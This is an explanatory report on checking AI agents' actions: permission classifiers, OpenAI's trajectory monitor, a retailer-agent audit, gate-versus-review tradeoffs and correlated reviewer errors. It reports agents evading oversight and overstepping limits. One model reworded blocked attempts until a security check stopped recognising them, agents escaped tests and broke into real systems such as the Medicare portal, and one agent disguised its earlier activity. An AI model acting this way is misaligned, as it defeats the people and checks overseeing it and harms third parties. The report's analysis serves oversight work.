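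For the manual sessions, the 6.3% is still close to a count of the actions this report covers. The software allowed them, sometimes because a person clicked "approve", and a later reviewer judged that the user had not really asked for them. Other records support the idea that a click often means little. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude showed them. People seem more willing to object when they can see what the agent is trying to do. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because a user may reject a plan for being a poor solution even if it is not dangerous.

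The grader is harder to trust on the second scale than on the first, because it has to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which the classifier got wrong in most of the misses from March. If the grading model shares that weakness, it will sometimes accept a vague request as consent, as the classifier did. It would then overlook some of the harm that the classifier let through in auto mode, while still catching harm that people had approved through inattention. People could check for this by grading a few hundred of the sessions without knowing which mode each came from, but the post reports no such check.

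### OpenAI's monitor of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the agents its employees use and reviews the agents' work within 30 minutes. The system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity across tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps through a task. Some of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

Such a review can flag actions but not block them, because an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. The monitor raised alerts on at most about one in 10,000 trajectories. The rate of unacceptable behaviour could be lower, because the alerts include tests and false alarms, or higher, because they leave out the cases that the monitor missed.

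OpenAI also reported that the monitor had caught every case that employees reported themselves. That is reassuring, but it covers only behaviour that someone noticed. Suppose agents overstepped in 50 sessions, and employees noticed and reported 10 of them. A monitor that flagged only those 10 would catch every reported case but miss 80% of the total. Employees are likely to notice conspicuous cases, such as the deletion of a file they needed, and those should also be easier for a monitor to catch. Both might miss an agent that read a folder it had no good reason to read.

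OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that showed the limits of judging actions one at a time. The model was built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a security check blocked its attempt to reach data it was not supposed to have, so it changed the form of the attempt until the check no longer recognised it. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

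OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When it does this, it gates the remaining steps and retrospectively flags the earlier ones.

In that case, the model had said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the check. Those comments would have given a reviewer strong evidence of what the sequence was for. Anthropic's classifier would not have seen them, because Anthropic removes the agent's text to keep the agent from arguing its way past the classifier. Anthropic regards its classifier and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as complementary. The classifier can stop a harmful action by a model that hides its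 reasons, and the monitor can catch a model whose individual actions look harmless.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it published no counts. The model ran again in a reconstructed environment and did not always attempt the same actions, a problem that Hagverdiyev avoided by freezing each request. Some of the improvement could therefore come from chance, or from the extra training that OpenAI had given the model in the meantime.

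### Wider coverage and a replayed incident

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October OpenAI had extended the monitoring to all internal Codex traffic, and to every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the system. First, probes look for patterns in the numbers inside the model. Next come a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and further automated investigation, and then people respond.

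With layers like these, a company can run a check that needs little compute on every action and save the one that needs more for a few cases. But as with Google Cloud's anomaly service, the first layer may never flag a routine but forbidden action, in which case the second check won't run on it.

OpenAI also replayed the record of a July incident through its new monitor. In that incident, its agents escaped a test environment and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The test is useful because the recorded actions were real and stayed the same. But OpenAI built the monitor after the incident and knew what to look for,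 and one incident cannot show how often the monitor would miss others. The alert would have given a person more than 30 hours to intervene, but it would not have stopped the agents by itself.

How much agent activity a monitor covers matters as much as how accurately it judges that activity. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports on a pilot study in which the research group METR estimated that OpenAI's internal monitor could cover only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic generated by GPT-5.5 and stronger models. Traffic the monitor doesn't cover produces no alerts however the agents behave, so a low number of alerts is partly a result of incomplete coverage. METR's estimate and OpenAI's claim about Codex do not necessarily conflict, because Codex is only one source of agent traffic and OpenAI was expanding the monitor's coverage at the time.

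### An audit of one company's marketing agent

Anthropic and OpenAI both judged their own products, but Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, audited an agent belonging to an unnamed online retailer. They first built a benchmark to test whether their reviewer could recognise violations that depend on earlier steps.

The core of the benchmark is 100 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair end in the same action, but only one breaks the rules. For example, an agent publishes a promotional change to a product page, but only one version of the workflow includes the approval that company policy requires. Other pairs differ in who will receive a message, what information a document has accumulated, or whether the agent has drifted from the user's request.

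A reviewer that saw only the final action found 9 of the 100 violations. A reviewer that first worked out the state of the workflow from the earlier steps and the company's records found 96. It also accepted 94% of the matching harmless cases, so it was not just refusing every publication. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the low score of 9 is partly due to their design, because they kept only cases in which no single step revealed the violation.

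Access to the earlier steps was not enough. One system that applied rules to the whole sequence, but did not work out facts such as "this draft contains internal prices" or "nobody has approved this", left 92% of the violations in place. The best existing safeguard in the comparison, a model that reasons about the sequence, left 39%. The successful reviewer was a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, told to write down the relevant state before giving a verdict. It could also consult approval records and labels marking sensitive data. An organisation whose records lack those labels should expect a lower score.

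Two people independently labelled 148 items without seeing the benchmark's answers, and largely agreed with each other and with the reviewer. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.90 between the two people and 0.88 between their combined verdict and the reviewer.

Cong and colleagues then applied the same method to four weeks of completed work by the retailer's marketing assistant, which drafts promotional text, reads customer data and sends campaign drafts to an outside marketing platform. The assistant did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks with only 8% of outcomes breaking a policy. But its "residual risk" in the audit was 61%. In a typical case, the agent sent the platform a draft, which looked routine but was a violation because the draft had earlier picked up cost prices or discount plans that were meant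 to stay inside the company.

Cong and colleagues define residual risk as a share of the risky trajectories, so the 61% figure does not mean that the agent broke policy in 61% of its work. They don't report how many trajectories they audited, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the figure. Some of the flags concern violations that had not yet done any damage, such as a draft that contained restricted information but had not left the company.

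Cong and colleagues checked each flag by rerunning the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment from which nothing reaches the outside world. They then applied fixed rules to the event log to see whether the action had broken a policy. Only confirmed flags counted towards the 61%. This protects against violations invented by the reviewer, because the rules don't rely on a language model.

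The confirmation has two gaps. The sandbox started from a state reconstructed from the record, so the replay could repeat any error in the reconstruction. For example, if a manager had approved a campaign by phone, the state would show no approval, and both the reviewer and the sandbox would find a violation. Also, only the flagged actions went through the sandbox, so the replay could remove false alarms but could not find violations the reviewer had missed.

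In the audit, judging one action took a median of 430 milliseconds and cost about $0.0028, or about $28 for 10,000 actions. One judgment in 20 took 1.9 seconds or longer, which could annoy a user if an agent waited for a verdict at every step. Cong and colleagues suggest judging actions with outside effects before they run, and reviewing internal ones later or by sampling. They did not try judging actions in advance on the live agent, and all of their verdicts came after the work was done.

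### Who set the labels

Each of these figures depends on whose judgment counted as correct, and outsiders can check very little of it.

| Study | What it examined | Who decided what was unacceptable | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions by employees' agents | Employees who refused an action, and later checks | The product, but not the 52 actions |
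| Anthropic, May and June | Flagged sessions from consenting customers | A model | The description of the method |
| OpenAI, March | Trajectories of internal coding agents | The monitor | Parts of the system, through METR's pilot |
| Cong and colleagues, benchmark | 100 pairs of scripted trajectories | The researchers, with two people checking a sample | The data and code, which are public |
| Cong and colleagues, audit | Four weeks of one retailer's agent | A model, with fixed rules confirming its flags | The method, but not who the retailer is |

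The results that are easiest to check are the least like ordinary use. Anyone can rerun the public benchmark, but its violations are scripted. The customers' sessions are the closest to everyday work, but privacy is a good reason not to publish them. A company could still let an outside group label a sample under confidentiality, much as METR examined OpenAI's monitor with internal access. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has already done related work for Anthropic. It tested the classifier on artificial attacks that Anthropic never saw, and found that an improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier one had missed. Tuning to the test is unlikely to explain that result, but the test covered deliberate attacks rather than everyday overreach.

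No published figure comes from people judging a random sample of allowed actions. Anthropic's 10,000 calls come closest, but Anthropic used them to count wrong blocks. Without a random sample that people have judged, nobody can estimate how often a deployed agent does something that a later review would refuse, because every other method starts with cases that a person or a system had already noticed. OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among the ways it now tests its monitor, and such audits could provide this estimate if they include trajectories that raised no alert.

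The sample would have to be large. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen trajectories and found nothing to refuse, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million trajectories would include about 10,000 bad ones, ten times the number of alerts that OpenAI reported. Asking users soon after each session what they had meant would also help, because many of the hardest cases depend on whether a person had agreed to something that the record does not state explicitly.

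## Incidents found afterwards, and what blocking beforehand changes

In the summer of 2026, several organisations searched their agents' records and found actions that nobody had noticed at the time. The dates they published show how long a later review can take to find an action, and how much longer the people affected may wait to be told.

### From the action to its discovery

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the later events from emails that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services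 Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare action during a review prompted by a different incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The government's systems had not detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why.

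The Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and that Anthropic began its review and stopped all such tests on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. On 27 July, it notified its testing partner, Irregular, and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

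The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring raised an alert about unusual data transfers, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

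| | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the discovery | Review after the Hugging Face break-in | Review after the Hugging Face break-in | General security alert |
| First action to discovery | Up to 54 days | 85 to 114 days | Up to 3 days |
| Discovery to notification | At least 29 days, to Services Australia | 3 days, to Irregular and the organisations | 6 days, to OpenAI |
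| Containment | Portal offline 5 days after the email | Tests stopped on the day the review began | Within an hour of the alert |

The hour in AISI's account starts at the alert, when its agents may already have been acting out of bounds for three days. AISI says monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Anthropic's review took about a day to find incidents that had been in the records for up to 16 weeks, so most of the delay came before anyone searched them. A weekly search could have found each incident within about a week, although Anthropic might not have known what to search for before OpenAI's disclosure.

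An incident can also be contained before the developer discovers it. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, and Anthropic learned of it only through the later review. In the Hugging Face case, unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say that OpenAI noticed the activity well after the threat had been contained.

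Difficulty in searching is a weaker explanation for the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the breach, and the report goes to EU and national authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company that rarely searches its records could therefore meet such a deadline and still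 report an action months after it happened.

It can be unclear when an incident was discovered, so measuring the time to discovery requires deciding whose knowledge counts. In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

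### What the incidents leave unknown

None of these accounts shows how many similar actions have not been found. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. But it searched only cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet, and it looked for signs that the model had done so. The count does not cover customers' agents or other kinds of overreach.

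OpenAI told ITPro that its review was still under way and that it was prioritizing cases by the type and severity of their effect on others (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Services Australia rated the Medicare incident "low" in impact, so similar cases might be among the last that OpenAI examines. Initial counts have also risen. After its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that the agent had accessed accounts on four more services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

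A second, independent search would give a rough estimate of how many bad runs the first one missed. Anthropic is discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. If METR searched them without seeing Anthropic's results and found five bad runs, four of which Anthropic had already found, then Anthropic would have found four-fifths of METR's cases. That would suggest a total of seven or eight bad runs, instead of the six Anthropic found. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to miss the same runs.

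The accounts also don't establish that a gate would have refused these actions. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but it reports no replay to support this. Whether a gate would have refused the actions depends partly on its rule. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the models could reach only simulated systems. A gate designed around that belief might have allowed an attack on a real company as part of the exercise, while one that allowed connections only to listed addresses would have refused it.

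According to OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 actions, the instructions in AISI's test named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. A reviewer who knows what AISI intended would refuse all 19 actions, but a gate would have had no explicit rule on internet use to enforce.

The controls on the Medicare portal worked at first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent got a "no" from them and then found a way around them. A log that recorded only the refusals would make this look like a success for the gate.

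### The facts that each check can use

A later reviewer may see more of the record than a gate did, and may also see facts that did not exist when the gate ran. A gate can gain the first advantage by reading more. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing a protected record among several agents' messages, so that no single message contained enough to identify it. A check that read each message separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited uses of the reassembled record, while one that read the messages together let through none. Both checks ran before the action, and both allowed 459 of the 480 permitted uses.

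A gate cannot have the second advantage. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims with the same 4,800-dollar estimate, and nothing on file distinguishes them. After the insurer pays, new estimates put three of them above the 5,000-dollar limit. Before payment, a gate can only approve all 100 claims or hold all 100, which delays 97 that were fine. A more capable model would not help, because the information that distinguishes the claims has not arrived yet. A review after the new estimates come in can identify the three, but by then the insurer has paid them.

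### Delay, mistakes and the agent's next step

A gate adds its decision time to every action it checks, whereas a later review lets work continue. The wait may be under a second for a software check, as in the audit by Cong and colleagues, but a person's approval can take hours. When a review is slow, bad actions accumulate before anyone looks. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and 1% are wrong, a review after one day would find two bad payments. A review after 83 days, the time between the Medicare action and OpenAI's email, would find 166.

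If a gate wrongly refuses an action, the agent may be unable to finish its work, whereas a false flag in a later review usually just takes some of a reviewer's time, unless the operator has set the system to suspend the agent automatically. If a gate wrongly allows an action, a later review can still catch the mistake and lead to a better rule. If the review also misses it, the same mistake can recur indefinitely.

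A refusal also changes what the agent does next. The Medicare agent kept trying after the portal refused it. In AISI's test, after someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer still rejected the code. These cases show that a refusal can lead an agent to do something worse, but not how often. If nobody refused an action, the record gives no direct evidence of how the agent would have responded to a refusal.

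A flag doesn't change what an agent does next unless someone acts on it. If an agent sends customer data to the wrong supplier every morning, a flag in a reviewer's queue won't stop the next transfer. The reviewer has to change the gate, correct the agent's instructions or suspend its access.

### What blocking can cost

To count lost work as well as prevented harm, Zhang and colleagues pair each prohibited use with one that the task requires and policy permits. They set *D* to 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead and *A* to 1 if the permitted one does. The score for the pair is

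*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

The system scores 1 only if it stops the first use and completes the second. A gate that refuses both uses or allows both gets a 0.

One of their experiments compared agents that used a saved copy of the old policy with agents that reread the current policy before proposing an action. It then added a gate that checked which policy version each of the second group's proposals was based on. Each condition had 240 cases, and the current policy authorised an action in 120 of them.

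| Condition | Wrong actions carried out, of 240 | Authorised actions carried out, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy of the old policy | 120 | 0 |
| Current policy, read again | 1 | 120 |
| Current policy, read again, plus a version check | 0 | 83 |

Rereading the policy removed nearly all the errors without losing any authorised work. The version check removed the last error but also refused 37 authorised actions, because each proposed action had to be not only permitted but also traceable to the current version and to the steps behind it. The gate could validate that traceability in only 170 of the 240 cases.

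Blocking 37 good actions to stop one bad one is worthwhile if the bad action does more than 37 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That could be true of releasing a confidential record, but it is unlikely for a routine file edit. The number of errors prevented is also much less certain than the number of good actions blocked. With one error in 240 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%, so a larger test might have shown that the version check prevents several errors or almost none.

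In a separate test, again with 240 cases per condition, the agents started from proposals based on the old policy. The gate stopped every wrong action, but none of the 120 authorised actions went through, even after Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a message explaining the mismatch and one chance to try again. When the agents read the current policy before making a proposal, all 120 went through. The models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might recover more often or succeed with more attempts.

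A gate's effect on the rest of an agent's work varied by model. In 24 test scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent received a legitimate task together with a prohibited action. A gate reduced the number of scenarios in which it carried out the prohibited action from 21 to 0. Successful tasks rose from 9 to 21, mainly because the benchmark counted the prohibited action as a failure. In 32 scenarios for Qwen3-32B, a gate reduced prohibited actions from 20 to 0, but successful tasks fell from 15 to 6. A second set of 32 scenarios for the same model showed no difference in successful tasks, although the agent carried out the prohibited action in only one ungated run. An organisation would need to measure both outcomes with its own agents, since the number of blocked actions does not measure how much useful work the gate prevented.

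### Rejecting stale permissions at execution

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes an "authority epoch", a version number that increases by one whenever there is a change in what an agent may do. Each approval carries the number from when it was issued, and a gate compares it with the current number just before the action takes effect.

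An agent's authority in this design depends on evidence that it can do the work safely. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market. The results remain valid after a crash, but they may no longer apply, because the agent now faces conditions that the tests did not cover. The system works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports. It then applies the policy to those claims to decide what the agent may do, without exceeding a limit that the agent's owner has set.

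In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which moves the epoch to 42. The gate at the end of the queue rejects the order because its epoch number is out of date. If the order is still worth making, it needs a complete new approval under epoch 42. Without this check, a worker processing the queue could accept the old approval.

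An epoch alone would not catch the insurance claim whose estimate rose from 4,800 to 7,200 dollars. The agent's authority to approve claims below 5,000 dollars has not changed, so neither has its epoch. Shajari therefore adds an optional second version number for the facts behind a particular approval. This number changes when the estimate does, and the payment then needs another decision.

Checking epochs can also block more actions than necessary. If an agent's trading limit falls from 10,000 to 8,000 dollars, a queued order for 500 dollars is still within the limit, but the gate will reject it until the system approves it again, because its approval has the old epoch. A change that increases the agent's authority has the same effect. Bhadane and colleagues' list of the facts behind each decision is more selective.

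The authority could change just after the comparison, so Shajari suggests that the system carrying out the action confirm the version in the same operation, for example with a database write that succeeds only if the version is still current. Some outside services may not support this. The epoch also can't advance in response to an event such as a market crash until the system detects it.

Shajari tested the design with scripted trading scenarios. A local gate rejected stale orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests did not cover the stronger protection at the moment of execution. They show that the mechanism works in one small implementation, but they did not measure how often it would prevent losses or interrupt good trades.

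### Choosing a check by reversibility

Whether an action needs a gate depends largely on how much of its harm someone could repair afterwards. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unacceptable, *H* the harm if an unacceptable action goes ahead, and *B* the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Let *r* be the share of the harm that a later review would, on average, find and repair. Ignoring the cost of the checks themselves, blocking is better than allowing the action and reviewing it later when

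*p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose an unacceptable action causes 10,000 dollars of harm and wrongly blocking an acceptable one costs 50 dollars. If nobody can repair the harm, blocking makes sense once the chance that the action is unacceptable exceeds about 0.5%. If a later review would recover 95% of the loss, the threshold rises to about 9%. These numbers are hard to estimate in practice, but one threshold should not apply to every tool, because some harms are easier to repair than others.

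| Type of effect | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | A file edit under version control | Allow the action and review it soon afterwards |
| Able to wait | A scheduled payment or an email | Hold the action, then check again before release |
| Open to compensation | An overpayment to a regular supplier | Gate large amounts and review small ones |
| Permanent | Disclosing a confidential record | Gate the action |

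Delaying execution lets a gate use some facts that would otherwise arrive too late. If 60% of revised estimates come in within two days of approval, holding payments for two days lets the insurer catch those cases before it pays, but everyone else also waits two days. The hold is useful only if something checks the claim again at the end. In the scripted test by Bhadane and colleagues, rechecking let the software hold 14 actions and left only one to compensate for.

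Compensation is a weaker remedy because it can fail. A supplier may refuse to return an overpayment or may have gone bankrupt. Removing the malicious package from the public registry stopped further downloads, but the code had already run on 15 real systems. In a case CybersecAsia describes, a booking agent cancelled another gym member's place. When its user told it to undo this, it replied that it could not.

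Reading a file can also have permanent effects, even though it doesn't change the file. OpenAI's agent mostly read material on the Medicare portal, and no later review could undo that. A gate that exempts all read-only tools, as Claude Code's auto mode does, therefore suits a public code library better than a store of confidential records.

An action can also become harder to reverse over time. An organisation that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted file within that time, so it might reasonably let an agent delete files and review the deletions later. But if the review takes 54 days, as OpenAI's may have done in the Medicare case, the last backup will be gone before anyone sees the flag. The organisation then needs faster reviews, longer-lasting backups or a gate on deletion.

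## What an operator can conclude from a flag

The chance that a flag is correct depends partly on the reviewer's error rates. It also depends on how many unacceptable actions there are, which an operator usually doesn't know.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose a reviewer judges 100,000 actions that a gate allowed. It has the error rates that Anthropic reported for its permission classifier on real work: a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%. Let α be the false positive rate, β the false negative rate and *u* the share of the actions that are unacceptable. The precision is then

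precision = (1 − β)*u* / ((1 − β)*u* + α(1 − *u*))

If 50 of the 100,000 actions are unacceptable, about 42 of 441 flags are correct, or 9%. If 500 are unacceptable, about 415 of 813 flags are correct, or 51%. Both counts of unacceptable actions are assumptions, since nobody has published a reliable count for a deployed agent. The reviewer raises about 400 false alarms in either case, and precision is higher in the second only because more of the actions are unacceptable.

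An operator could try to work backwards from the number of flags. With *F* flags among *N* actions, the estimated number of unacceptable actions is

*U* = (*F* − α*N*) / (1 − β − α)

For 600 flags, this gives an estimate of about 240. But the 0.4% comes from roughly 40 blocked calls in 10,000, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.29% and 0.54%. As the rate rises across that range, the estimate falls from about 375 to about 70. Having people check a random sample of the flags works better. If they confirm 30 out of 100, the precision is probably between 21% and 40%, and this method doesn't require assuming an error rate for the reviewer.

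The 441 flags are worth reading even at 9% precision, but a system that suspended an agent at every flag would be wrong about 10 times out of 11.

### Why the reviewer must differ from the gate

These figures assume that the reviewer catches 83% of the unacceptable actions that the gate missed. The reviewer will catch fewer if it tends to make the same mistakes as the gate.

Suppose agents attempt 300 unacceptable actions and the gate misses 17% of them, or 51. A rule engine that applies the same rules to the same inputs will allow all 51 again. A reviewer with the same miss rate, but whose mistakes are independent of the gate's, will find about 42. In between, if ρ is the correlation between the two judges' misses, the reviewer finds this share of what the gate missed:

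(1 − β)(1 − ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they choose the better of two chatbot answers. It compared frontier models, the most capable ones from large developers, with small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The last column below applies the formula to these correlations, assuming every reviewer misses 17%.

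| Gate and reviewer | Correlation of errors | Found, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0 | 42 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 39 |
| Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 25 |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 19 |
| The same rules and inputs | 1 | 0 |

In this test, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did, so using a reviewer from another company may help less than an operator would expect. Permission decisions are a different task, though, and errors there could be more or less correlated.

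The open-weight models were independent but less accurate, choosing the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier models. A reviewer that missed 34% of unacceptable actions would find about 30 of the 51, still more than a second frontier model would. But if it also wrongly flagged 34% of acceptable actions, it would raise about 34,000 false alarms in 100,000 actions. A weaker model is therefore more useful as a second opinion on a small set of risky actions than as a reviewer of every action.

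An operator can't always tell from precision that a reviewer is redundant. If the reviewer shares the gate's false alarms and misses to the same degree, the numbers of correct and wrong flags are both multiplied by 1 − ρ, so the reviewer finds fewer violations but its precision stays the same.

Perhaps the judges only agree in error because some cases are hard for everyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how often the open-weight models got each pair wrong, and the correlation among frontier models hardly changed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. With *n* judges and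 an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The same is true of many disputes about what a user's instruction allows.

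Models can also arrive at the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When one model marked another's work, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Using a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

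Changing what the reviewer can see is probably more reliable than changing the model. Any reviewer without access to the fact that makes an action unacceptable is likely to miss the violation, regardless of who built the reviewer. The checker in Wu and Gong's experiment found more than twice as many violations as a simple text filter, mainly because it had information about who could read each file.

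The agent that took an action should not review it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to taking them. The models often rated the same action as safer in the follow-up. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Tests that use another model's actions largely miss the problem, so an operator should test a self-reviewing agent on actions it has just taken.

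### Tracing a flag to its cause

To find out why a reviewer refused an action, an operator can replay the decision four times with the same reviewer. In the notation from Fatmi's paper, *A* is the action, *P* and *S* are the old rules and facts, and *P′* and *S′* are the new ones:

1. old facts and old rules, Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*)
2. new facts only, Eval(*A*, *P*, *S′*)
3. new rules only, Eval(*A*, *P′*, *S*)
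4. new facts and new rules, Eval(*A*, *P′*, *S′*)

For the insurance claim, where the agent may approve amounts below 5,000 dollars alone, the results depend on what changed:

| What happened | Old facts, old rules | New facts only | New rules only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate rises from 4,800 to 7,200 | Allow | Escalate | Allow | Escalate |
| The estimate stays at 4,800 and the limit falls to 4,000 | Allow | Allow | Escalate | Escalate |
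| The estimate rises from 3,800 to 4,500 and the limit falls to 4,000 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Escalate |
| The estimate rises from 4,800 to 7,200 and the limit rises to 8,000 | Allow | Escalate | Allow | Allow |
| Nothing changes, but a second reader thinks the 4,800 leaves out repairs | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |

When the estimate rises to 4,500 and the limit falls to 4,000, neither change alone explains the refusal, so an operator who tested only one would find no cause. When the estimate and the limit both rise, a review under today's rules raises no flag. But if the insurer paid after the estimate rose and before the limit did, the payment needed a senior reviewer at the time. Finding such cases requires a replay with the facts and rules from the payment date.

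A refusal in the first run means the reviewer reached a different decision from the gate on the same evidence. Either they interpret the rule differently or one of them made a mistake.

The four runs give the same results whether the estimate arrived after the approval or was misread at the time and corrected later, so the operator has to check when the 7,200 first appeared in a source document. If it was there before the approval, it counts as an old fact. The operator also has to check which version of the rules the gate applied, because it may not be the one the organisation had adopted.

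If the reviewer is a rule engine, the operator needs to run each combination only once, but if it is a model, the operator should repeat all four runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five repetitions when researchers use models to rank other models. Five may be too few for a single disputed action, since a model that refuses it 20% of the time has a 33% chance of allowing it in all five. Suppose the model refuses three times in ten runs with the old facts and nine times in ten with the new facts. If the facts made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the new facts probably matter. Three refusals against five would be weak evidence that they do.

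The operator should repeat the review of the flagged case itself, because individual cases can differ greatly from the average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each of two models changed its verdict more than 20% of the time on eight of the 29 questions, well above its average rate.

Repeating a review measures only how stable the reviewer is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two models that gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured an answer because of its position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in both positions. Ayyagari also tested 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Twelve held in every repetition with the main judge, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. A person or a different kind of reviewer should therefore also look at the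 evidence for an important flag.

### Matching the response to the cause

Once the operator knows the cause, it suggests where the problem lies and what to do about it.

| Cause of the refusal | Agent | Gate | Rules | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
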